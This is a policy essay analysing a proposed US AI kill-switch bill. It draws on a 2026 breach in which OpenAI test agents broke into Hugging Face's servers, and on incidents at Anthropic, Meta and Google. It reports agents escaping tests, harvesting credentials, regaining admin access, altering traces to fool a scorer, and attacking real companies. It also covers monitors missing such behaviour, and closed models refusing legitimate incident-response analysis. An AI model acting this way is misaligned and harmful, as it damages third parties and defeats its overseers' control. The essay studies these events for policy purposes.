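Hugging Face makes money when people use open models. The platform is free to join, but larger customers pay for extras such as user management, security tools and better access to computing power. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) names Google and Nvidia among the paying customers. *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) reports that the company had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026. The company would gain users from a law that favoured open models, but a law that made them harder to publish could threaten its whole business.

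International Business Times' *Hugging Face CEO Says Super Excited to Join Nvidia, Defends Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia would pay Hugging Face's stockholders about $11.9 billion for the company, plus up to about $1 billion in shares to retain employees. The total is more than 100 times the July revenue figure, so the price must depend largely on the expected growth of open models. The deal still needs regulators' approval and should close in the first half of 2027, which gives Delangue a reason to avoid fights in Washington until then.

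Nvidia has its own reasons to want open models to spread. Huang told CNBC that cloud providers account for only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. Even if he keeps that promise, Nvidia will sell more chips as more companies run their own models.

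On August 2 Delangue had spoken well of Nvidia twice, crediting it with the model that Hugging Face used against the attack and citing an open letter in which Huang and other technology executives urged the government to support open models. He and Huang later told CNBC that Delangue had reached out first, over the summer, and Delangue said the letter came before their talks. Neither gave a date for the first conversation, so the talks could have begun before or after the CBS interview.

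It is less clear that his interests gave him a reason to oppose this bill. Hugging Face's annual revenue was a little over $100 million, far below the $500 million threshold for a covered entity. The companies most likely to be covered sold closed models, and an order against one of them might send customers to open alternatives. Self-interest could therefore have led him to endorse the bill as a burden on his competitors. On the other hand, CISA could lower the thresholds every year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available. The sale to Nvidia could also matter because the draft counts affiliates' revenue together, so Hugging Face's earnings from any covered technology would be added to Nvidia's once the sale closed.

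Delangue himself is quick to see commercial motives in other people's arguments about safety. In June, discussing the US government's scrutiny of Anthropic's Mythos model, he said that being called "too dangerous" can be good marketing for an AI company. He thought it fair for the government to seek more transparency, but he warned against imposing the same constraints on startups and universities, which have far fewer resources. The bill's revenue threshold would exempt nearly all of them. In an interview with Turing Post, he also discussed how safety can serve as a cover for business interests.

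He is probably right about the marketing, since government concern about a model suggests that it is capable. But a model can still be dangerous when its maker profits from that reputation. The July attack, for example, advertised the abilities of OpenAI's agents and also compromised Hugging Face's servers.

By the same reasoning, Delangue's interest may explain why he makes his argument, but his critics cannot use it to show that his premises are false or that his conclusion does not follow. His claim that the attacking models were unreleased does not rest on his word alone, because OpenAI's own report confirms it for the main one. His claim that closed models refused to help during the attack deserves more caution, since it rests largely on his own company's account. An interest is most damaging when a person chooses which lessons to draw. Delangue was promoting open models long before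 July 2026 and would probably have found support for them in almost any breach, so readers have good reason to look for evidence he had no reason to mention, such as how often attackers use open models too.

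## The case for a government shutdown power

Delangue's preferred remedies are liability, disclosure and open models, which all leave the decision to stop a model with the company running it. Lieu wants the government to be able to make that decision too.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, begins with the change from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act. He has a computer science degree and has experimented with agents. When he had one pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, he opened a new email account for it because he couldn't predict what it would do with the messages in his real one. He worries that agents lack a person's sense of what is off limits. He gives the example of sending his son out with $4 for milk that turns out to cost $5. His son would come home without the milk rather than rob a bank for the other dollar. But in April, an agent trying to fix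 a credentials problem deleted a software company's entire production database. Lieu also cites the July breach, and disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their models had got into outside systems during tests.

These cases are good evidence that agents do harmful things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for another of Lieu's claims, that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes that claim from his statement on the bill. An agent that deletes a database has not resisted being switched off. The July agents did rebuild their access when Hugging Face closed a route, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Lieu also exaggerates when he writes that advanced models "will stop at nothing" to finish a task, since at least one of the July agents chose not to damage Hugging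 Face's machines. The argument for a switch doesn't depend on either claim, because a company may need to stop a model that is only making expensive mistakes, and it can't count on doing so unless it has built the means beforehand.

Lieu points out that factories, subways, power grids and jet skis all have kill switches. The owner or operator holds the switch in these examples, so they support requiring companies to have one. He compares the government's power to order a shutdown to product recalls, in which federal agencies can take contaminated food, hazardous toys and unsafe cars off the market. This comparison is closer. Most American recalls are voluntary, partly because companies know that an agency could compel them, and a shutdown power might likewise work mainly by prompting companies to act first. But people can usually keep driving a recalled car until a garage repairs it, whereas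 shutting down a model takes it away from every customer at once.

Both sponsors deny that they want to hold AI back. Moran said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that AI will keep advancing, "and it should". Lieu, in a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), compared the bill to crash testing for cars and said it would not slow companies down in building their models. He added that the bill as written would not affect open models, because a developer cannot recall or repair weights that people have already downloaded.

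Lieu's remaining argument is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and he cites a government action in June as evidence.

### The directive of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, the more capable model, to selected users because of its hacking ability.

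Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a shutdown, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not detail the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the model's guardrails. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks,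 so a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger. Lieu writes that the government had concluded the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. That may be true, but he presents it as fact even though Commerce never publicly gave that reason.

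The legal basis is clearer. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials call such a notice an "is-informed letter" and do not publish it. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

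Using one against an AI model was new in several ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

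The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now provide that model to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the directive ended on June 30, and Tom's Hardware reports that access returned the next day. Commerce had still not explained its decision, according to the headline of Zafar's (2026) *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

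The letter named foreign users, but American customers lost both models too. They included the infrastructure operators that the government later decided to trust, which lost access for two weeks. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Other AI companies also had reason to worry, since any of them could receive a similar letter.

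### What the June episode proves

Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade power never meant for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The record mostly supports him. The government relied on a new legal theory, kept its reasons secret, and imposed a restriction aimed at foreigners that took the models away from Americans as well. Just Security, which has no stake in the bill, similarly concluded at the time that Commerce might have no option except one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader AI safety rules. Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was set out in statute and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

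It is much less clear that Lieu's bill would have helped. A jailbreak alone is not a covered incident, so DHS would have had no grounds for an order in June. Even if the government was right to step in over Fable 5, it would still have needed export controls to do so.

The bill would also leave those controls in place, since it amends the Homeland Security Act and not export law. A future administration that wanted to avoid the bill's conditions could send another letter. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but this might not have prevented the wider outage, because Anthropic had difficulty knowing which users were foreign. The June episode is a strong argument for a statutory procedure, but a weaker one for this bill.

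### Who supports a kill switch

The bill requires companies to have a kill switch and gives the government the power to order them to use it. People often discuss these provisions as one, but the requirement has much wider support than the government's power.

Four advocacy groups back the whole bill: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, stressed the bill's requirement on companies, saying that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control.

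Among the AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to endorsing the idea. *AI kill switches may need to be mandatory* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told the BBC in September that most AI companies already had ways to turn their systems off. He asked whether the law should require a switch and "is that kill switch verifiable by a third party?" He said society might eventually want rules on this. Clark was raising a question more than making a demand, and he was talking about a switch the company would control. But his question about third-party verification went further than the draft, which doesn't require the company or an outsider to test the switch.

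In its June statement, Anthropic also accepts a government power to "block unsafe deployments." But that could mean stopping a release, which a company can support without supporting emergency orders from DHS.

Other executives have asked for restraint in more general terms. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Neither statement commits OpenAI to a shutdown power. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several other companies have agreed to show the US authorities new AI tools before release, but this arrangement is voluntary and does not require a kill switch, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*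 (2026).

The White House has also favoured voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up the pre-release review that Brennan raised with Delangue and let developers choose whether to take part. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used compulsion against Anthropic, so the administration evidently accepts federal intervention in some cases. Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in the November midterm elections. Before the vote, Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, a threat against Democratic legislation in general rather than this bill specifically.

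Lieu bases his claim of public support on a poll in which, he writes, 86% of voters backed requiring AI companies to keep the ability to throttle or shut off their systems. He doesn't give the question's wording, the sample or the pollster. The wording could matter a lot, since few people would say no if asked whether a company should be able to turn off its own dangerous machine. Support for that requirement also doesn't show how many voters would trust DHS with the decision. Steinhauser cites a poll that his own group took just before the midterms, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That is too broad to count as support for any kill switch.

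### Use against a company the government dislikes

The day after the bill was introduced, Stan (2026) warned in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The objection would apply to any administration, but the June directive strengthens it. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. When Commerce then restricted only Anthropic's models, without explaining why, some people suspected that the government was targeting the company. Just Security reported this as speculation. Officials had received a specific warning about Fable 5, which offers an innocent explanation, but secrecy made it impossible to dispel the suspicion.

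If the bill had been law in November 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, would have made the decision. He would have had to consult both Lutnick, who signed the June letter, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The president can fire all three, so their consultation would be a weak check on a president who wanted to punish a company.

The bill's supporters can reply that its other checks are better than what exists now. DHS would have to find that a defined incident had happened, keep its order proportionate and explain itself to Congress, and the company could go to court. None of these checks applied to the letter Anthropic received. Supporters can also argue that an administration that wants to harm a company already has other ways to do it.

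This answers part of the objection, but the definition of a covered incident is broad. If one concealed action by a model is enough, several leading companies might have a covered incident in the same month, and the secretary could pursue the one he liked least. The proportionality requirement limits how severe an order can be, but not which company DHS targets. A company would also stay under the order while DHS considered its petition, and even a week offline could send customers to a rival. The bill would make abuse easier to see and to challenge afterwards. A narrower list of incidents, or a rule that an order lapses unless a judge confirms it within a few days, would do more to prevent abuse.

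Giving the switch only to companies would remove this danger, but a company loses revenue whenever it shuts down a model, and it may be slow to admit that something has gone wrong. The government's power matters most when the company won't act or disagrees about how dangerous the model is.

### Hospitals, banks and other users

A shutdown order affects everyone who relies on the model, most of whom have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that depend on the model. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, or a bank uses one to screen payments for fraud, a sudden shutdown could itself put people at risk.

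An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would probably do much more damage than the one in June, especially if it covered the older versions too. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been on general release for less than a week, so few customers could have rebuilt important work around it. Customers could also go back to Anthropic's older models.

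Lieu replies that the response is "graduated by design". The draft partly supports him. Suspending a single account would not interrupt a hospital's service. DHS would have to consider backup systems when writing its rule, but it would not have to require them, and the draft does not oblige a hospital or bank to keep one. A graduated response also helps only when the problem is confined to some users or functions. If the model were behaving dangerously everywhere, DHS would have to choose between leaving it running and cutting everyone off.

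Organisations that depend on a single model risk disruption with or without the bill. In November, outages hit email, air travel and banking, and Clayton said officials had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation behind them. Essential services can lose their software without a government order, so they need backups anyway. The risk of disruption is therefore a good reason to require backups and keep orders narrow, but a weak reason to deny the government the power to stop a model that is doing greater harm. Officials would still have to weigh the two harms quickly and with incomplete information.

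### Whether DHS could make the judgement

CISA, which would administer the bill for DHS, specialises in protecting networks. That expertise would help in a case like the July breach, where the visible signs were stolen credentials and compromised servers. It would help less in deciding whether a model had pursued a goal its developer did not intend, or had hidden a capability from a monitor. The independent investigators of the July breach spent days at OpenAI's offices on such questions, and DHS might have only hours to answer them.

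This also weakens Lieu's comparison with recalls. The agencies he names have long experience with unsafe food, toys and cars, and can usually examine the product, but DHS would depend heavily on the company for its evidence. DW similarly argues that even if the bill passes, the switch will work only if private companies cooperate in carrying out an order.

Supporters can answer that agencies tend to build expertise once they have responsibility for a subject, and that an agency with no duties in this area has little reason to hire for it. They can also point out that the secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both points are reasonable, but hiring and consultation would not help much in the first months, when DHS could already issue orders and CISA would still be writing its standards. Requiring technical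 advice from outside the government before a full shutdown order would partly make up for the missing expertise, but it would also delay the order.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is misdirected. Giella reports that he told NBC News there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that talk of a kill switch shows how non-technical some participants are. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July agents did take over other people's computers, so that part of his description is out of date, but he is right that their developer could still stop them. A company also needs monitoring to know when to use a kill switch. Gates's argument is strongest as a claim about priorities, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July but did not know for more than a week that it should.

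### Progress in Congress

The first kill-switch bill to reach the floor of either chamber after the breach was John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, not Lieu's bill. On September 16 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Senators never voted on the bill, although the headline of the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) gives the impression that the chamber rejected it.

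Kennedy's bill contained only the less disputed half of Lieu's idea. It would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the companies would have decided when to use it. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy saw this as the only AI measure with a chance in the near term. He wanted to guard against a model that improved itself until people could no longer control it.

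Paul thought the requirement was open-ended and could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. The next day, Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quoted Paul as saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, took Paul's side.

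His complaint about haste was fair, since unanimous consent would have skipped the debate in which senators could have fixed the bill's scope. His medical example is weaker against the House bill, because few makers of prescription software would meet its cost and revenue thresholds. But someone who objects to a switch that companies control is unlikely to prefer one that DHS can order them to use.

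Kennedy told Fox News that he saw no appetite among Republican senators for acting on AI. Members of both parties had said much the same to the Associated Press that week. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained it as a habit of Congress: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The July breach had evidently not been enough to prompt action.

Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. It had been there since July. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass it within the year, and on November 9 he told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Kennedy had already judged that passing an AI bill in that period would probably be impossible. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends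 on January 3, 2027, it will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu's position has improved more than his bill's. On November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House, and in January he will join the leadership that sets the agenda of a Democratic majority. He will be better able to press for a hearing and a vote than he was in July.

He will also have to deal with other AI bills, including one he is drafting on testing, auditing and disclosure. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers audits, transparency and incident reports. As introduced, it would have stopped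 states from imposing new obligations in those areas. Lieu opposes federal rules that prevent states from requiring more, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws.

A kill switch could pass as part of a larger package built from these bills, but a dispute over state powers could hold it up. Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, so Lieu will need either Trump's agreement or enough Republicans besides Moran for a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

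## Whether a shutdown order would have stopped the breach

Lieu and Moran cite the July breach as an example of the danger their bill addresses. The week they introduced it, Tom's Hardware pointed out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power, because the breach happened during a test. That is probably right, though DHS could argue otherwise. Timing is a bigger problem than whether the law would have applied, because OpenAI found out about the attack nearly a week after it had ended.

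### Whether the bill would cover the model

OpenAI has not published the cost of the prototype that did most of the damage, but it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model of that size would almost certainly meet the $100 million computing test. The draft's word "developed" is broad enough to include both the reinforcement learning that began in May or June and the long and expensive training that came before it, though OpenAI might argue that the prototype's training began only with the reinforcement learning.

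The bigger obstacle seems to be that OpenAI never released the prototype. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. In the draft, however, that condition is part of the definition of a covered entity, meaning the company. An AI system is covered technology if it cost enough to develop, even if no one outside the company has used it. If OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model.

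OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the company has duties only for the models it sells, because a covered entity must both offer and earn its $500 million from "such technology". DHS has the slightly stronger reading of the text, but Congress could settle the point by adding "whether or not the entity makes it available".

If "such technology" means a single model, the revenue test would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and could not bring Anthropic under the bill before January 2027. Developers now replace their best models every few months. A court would probably avoid this odd result by adding up the revenue from all of a company's expensive models. OpenAI would then easily meet the threshold, but few other companies would. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget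 that the threshold is "very, very high".

OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, so DHS could reach that model more easily than the prototype, but Sol played the smaller part in the attack. An order taking it off the market would have left the prototype running and hurt customers because of behaviour that OpenAI's production settings almost eliminate.

### Whether an escaped test is still a test

The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all running as part of a test.

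DHS's best reply is that the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test. Under the draft, red-teaming requires a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and they were not a simulation. The exclusion is meant for misdeeds that testers try to provoke, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to provoke an attack on Hugging Face.

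This reply covers red-teaming but not the undefined "other structured testing". The definition of red-teaming even helps OpenAI, because it makes a controlled environment one of red-teaming's distinguishing features, which implies that other structured testing can happen without one. DHS could answer that courts often read a general phrase in light of the example before it, and that breaking into Hugging Face was never part of the test's structure. But OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which makes it harder to say where the test stopped.

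DHS has the better argument about the bill's purpose, but OpenAI has the better one about its wording and would probably win, since a court would want clear language before upholding penalties of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors' references to the breach don't settle the matter. As Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted, the posted draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure, so the sponsors could hardly have written the exclusion with this attack in mind. The version they introduced on July 23 kept the exclusion, although OpenAI had said two days earlier that the attack arose from an internal evaluation. They may have thought the bill covered the attack anyway, or may have missed the problem.

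This doubt would restrain a cautious secretary more than a bold one, because a company has to obey an order while DHS reconsiders it.

Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion when a model gains access to a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. Consent is a better criterion than escape because a model can get into other people's systems without escaping. The amendment would have to change the text in two places, since the draft repeats the exclusion in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

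### Which kind of incident it was

Even without the exclusion, the breach would not fit two of the four kinds of covered incident. Nobody told the agents to shut down during the attack, so there was no shutdown instruction for them to sabotage. Nobody died, and nothing public suggests losses near $100 million.

Concealment comes closer, because the agents that Wijk and colleagues caught altering their own traces were trying to fool a scorer they expected to detect cheating, and detecting cheating is much like monitoring. But the agents altered the traces within the test, to fool the test's own scorer. The exclusion would therefore probably still cover this, even if a court decided that the break-in at Hugging Face was outside the test.

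The breach best fits a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One noted in its reasoning that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI could argue that the agents were pursuing a passing score, as intended, but it has written that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and would struggle to retract that in court.

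### What OpenAI knew, and when

Even if a court had settled all these questions in DHS's favour, OpenAI's report to DHS would not have been due until August 4. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. By August 4, OpenAI had blocked the test, halted all use of the prototype and stopped the last related version.

DHS would not have had to wait for that report, because the secretary can act on information from anyone. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the breach, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible, so DHS would have had no company to send an order to. Even a well-informed secretary would have had less than 13 hours to consult two other officials and determine that a covered incident had occurred before the agents' control spread across Hugging Face's machines.

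The reporting rule might have done more good in the spring. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents had accessed the internet when they were forbidden to. If the team had reported this within 15 days, DHS would have known by June 10, a month before the break-in. The draft's exclusion for testing might not have applied, because these agents were in training runs and the draft doesn't mention training. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated research project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The June 27 alarm would have been less useful because it came from a test, and a report would not have been due until July 12, when agents were already inside Hugging Face.

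But the 15 days start only when a company "becomes aware of a covered incident", and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff thought they had seen anything that serious in May or June. The staff who answered the June alarm could have stopped the run but saw no need. OpenAI was able to stop its agents all along, but it did not understand what they were doing and had no rule telling staff to stop a run when in doubt.

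OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software, had it been running in July, would have raised the alarm a day before the break-in. If that is right, the rule would probably have prevented the attack.

OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, though. Anthropic ran similar new monitors on records of its own models' break-ins and found that they would have missed the one that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated the claim as true. In July, monitoring would have helped much more than a shutdown order, but it could still miss a future attack.

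Stopping inference also works only while the developer controls the machines and the weights. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. If the agents had copied the weights to someone else's computers, neither OpenAI nor DHS could have switched off the copy. Shutting down a model doesn't remove anything it has stolen or built. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators again.

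### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. It found a fourth incident in August. In all four, Claude models were attempting exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

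Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In each of four runs, it continued after recognising that the company was real. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

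Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it altered the other company's systems, though an AI system wrote that summary.

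*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had been one of the few large developers with no such lapse to report. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests that Irregular ran. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one run and used exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. The company also said it did not consider Gemini's behavior misalignment.

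The bill would have done even less about these incidents than about the July breach. They all happened in tests, and DHS could not easily argue that the models had escaped. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors put Anthropic's and Meta's models online, while an OpenAI agent got online by exploiting an unknown flaw. DHS could say that an environment with an open internet connection was never controlled, but it would then face the same problem with "other structured testing".

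It would also be hard to show that Anthropic's models had caused a covered incident. Anthropic found that they never tried to hide evidence of their actions and pursued only the exercise. This is the company's own assessment, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. If it is correct, the models were pursuing the intended goal by harmful means. They were not disobeying an instruction either, because no prompt specified which systems they could attack. Besides amending the testing exclusion, Congress would therefore need to add a fifth kind of covered incident: unauthorised access by a model to someone else's computer system. DHS would then not have to prove what the agent's goal was.

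Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute's testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. Because no model had escaped and nobody had misconfigured anything, a rule about escapes would not cover this case, but a rule based on the owner's consent could.

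A shutdown order would have come much too late for any of Anthropic's incidents. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the earliest of the first three incidents it found about three months afterwards, and the January incident in August, about seven months afterwards. Neither of the two affected organisations it initially managed to contact had noticed. Anthropic publicly disclosed the first three within a week of finding them, less than half the time the bill would allow for a confidential report. It disclosed the January incident in September.

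The bill would also not apply to Irregular, the firm these incidents have in common, because it tests other companies' models and has no large AI business of its own. Its spokesperson told The Record that three of the incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether other companies had had the same problem. After Meta's disclosure, a letter from Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for tests of the most advanced models. Standards and containment rules would suit these cases better than a shutdown power, because they would apply before a model reached anyone else's system.

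### A model already on sale

Lieu said in August that the hacks made his bill more urgent. But in the same interview, according to his office, he described a power to be used "after you complete your model". The bill makes much more sense for a finished model that customers are using.

Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year from a model that banks use to run agents. After an update, the agents start collecting passwords they don't need and leaving this out of the logs that the company's monitoring system reads. One bank notices and tells the company and CISA. The company agrees something is wrong, but it expects to fix the problem within a week and wants to keep the model running until then.

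None of the doubts about July would apply here. The model is expensive and on sale, its revenue is four times the threshold, and no test is under way. Hiding actions from a monitoring system is a covered incident even if it causes no damage. DHS knows which company should receive the order. The agents are still collecting passwords, so an order on the third day would prevent harm. DHS could have the company suspend the affected accounts first, and stop inference altogether if that failed.

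The penalties would also give the company a reason to obey. Taking the model offline for a week would cost the company about $38 million in revenue, while defying a shutdown order for that long could cost it up to $140 million in fines. Without the bill, the company would weigh the lost revenue against lawsuits that might never be filed.

The incidents of 2026 offer little evidence on whether a company would hold out like this. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day, and OpenAI halted its prototype five days after linking it to the breach, but neither had to cut off a paying customer. OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alarm in June, and a product with millions of users would be much harder to switch off than a test.

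## Whether open models make defenders safer

A shutdown order would take a model away from an attacker. Delangue would rather make sure the victim has one too, so that neither side is much stronger. His main evidence is what Hugging Face did in July.

### What GLM 5.2 did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff first sent the more than 17,000 recorded actions to leading closed models through the providers' commercial services. The analysis required including real attack commands and malicious code in the requests, and the providers' guardrails blocked them. According to Hugging Face, the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models in its first disclosure, but noze reports that it identified them in a later timeline as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

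The staff turned to GLM 5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in mid-June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs turned up only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found. GLM 5.2 helped decode the rest, which mattered because a company can't replace a stolen password it doesn't know about. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

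Some accounts give GLM 5.2 a larger role. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, writes that it helped contain the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, report that Hugging Face used it both to detect the breach and to respond to it. Hugging Face's own disclosure doesn't support these accounts. It doesn't identify the language model that flagged the intrusion, and it mentions GLM 5.2 only in connection with the analysis. SC Media also distinguishes the detection from the analysis.

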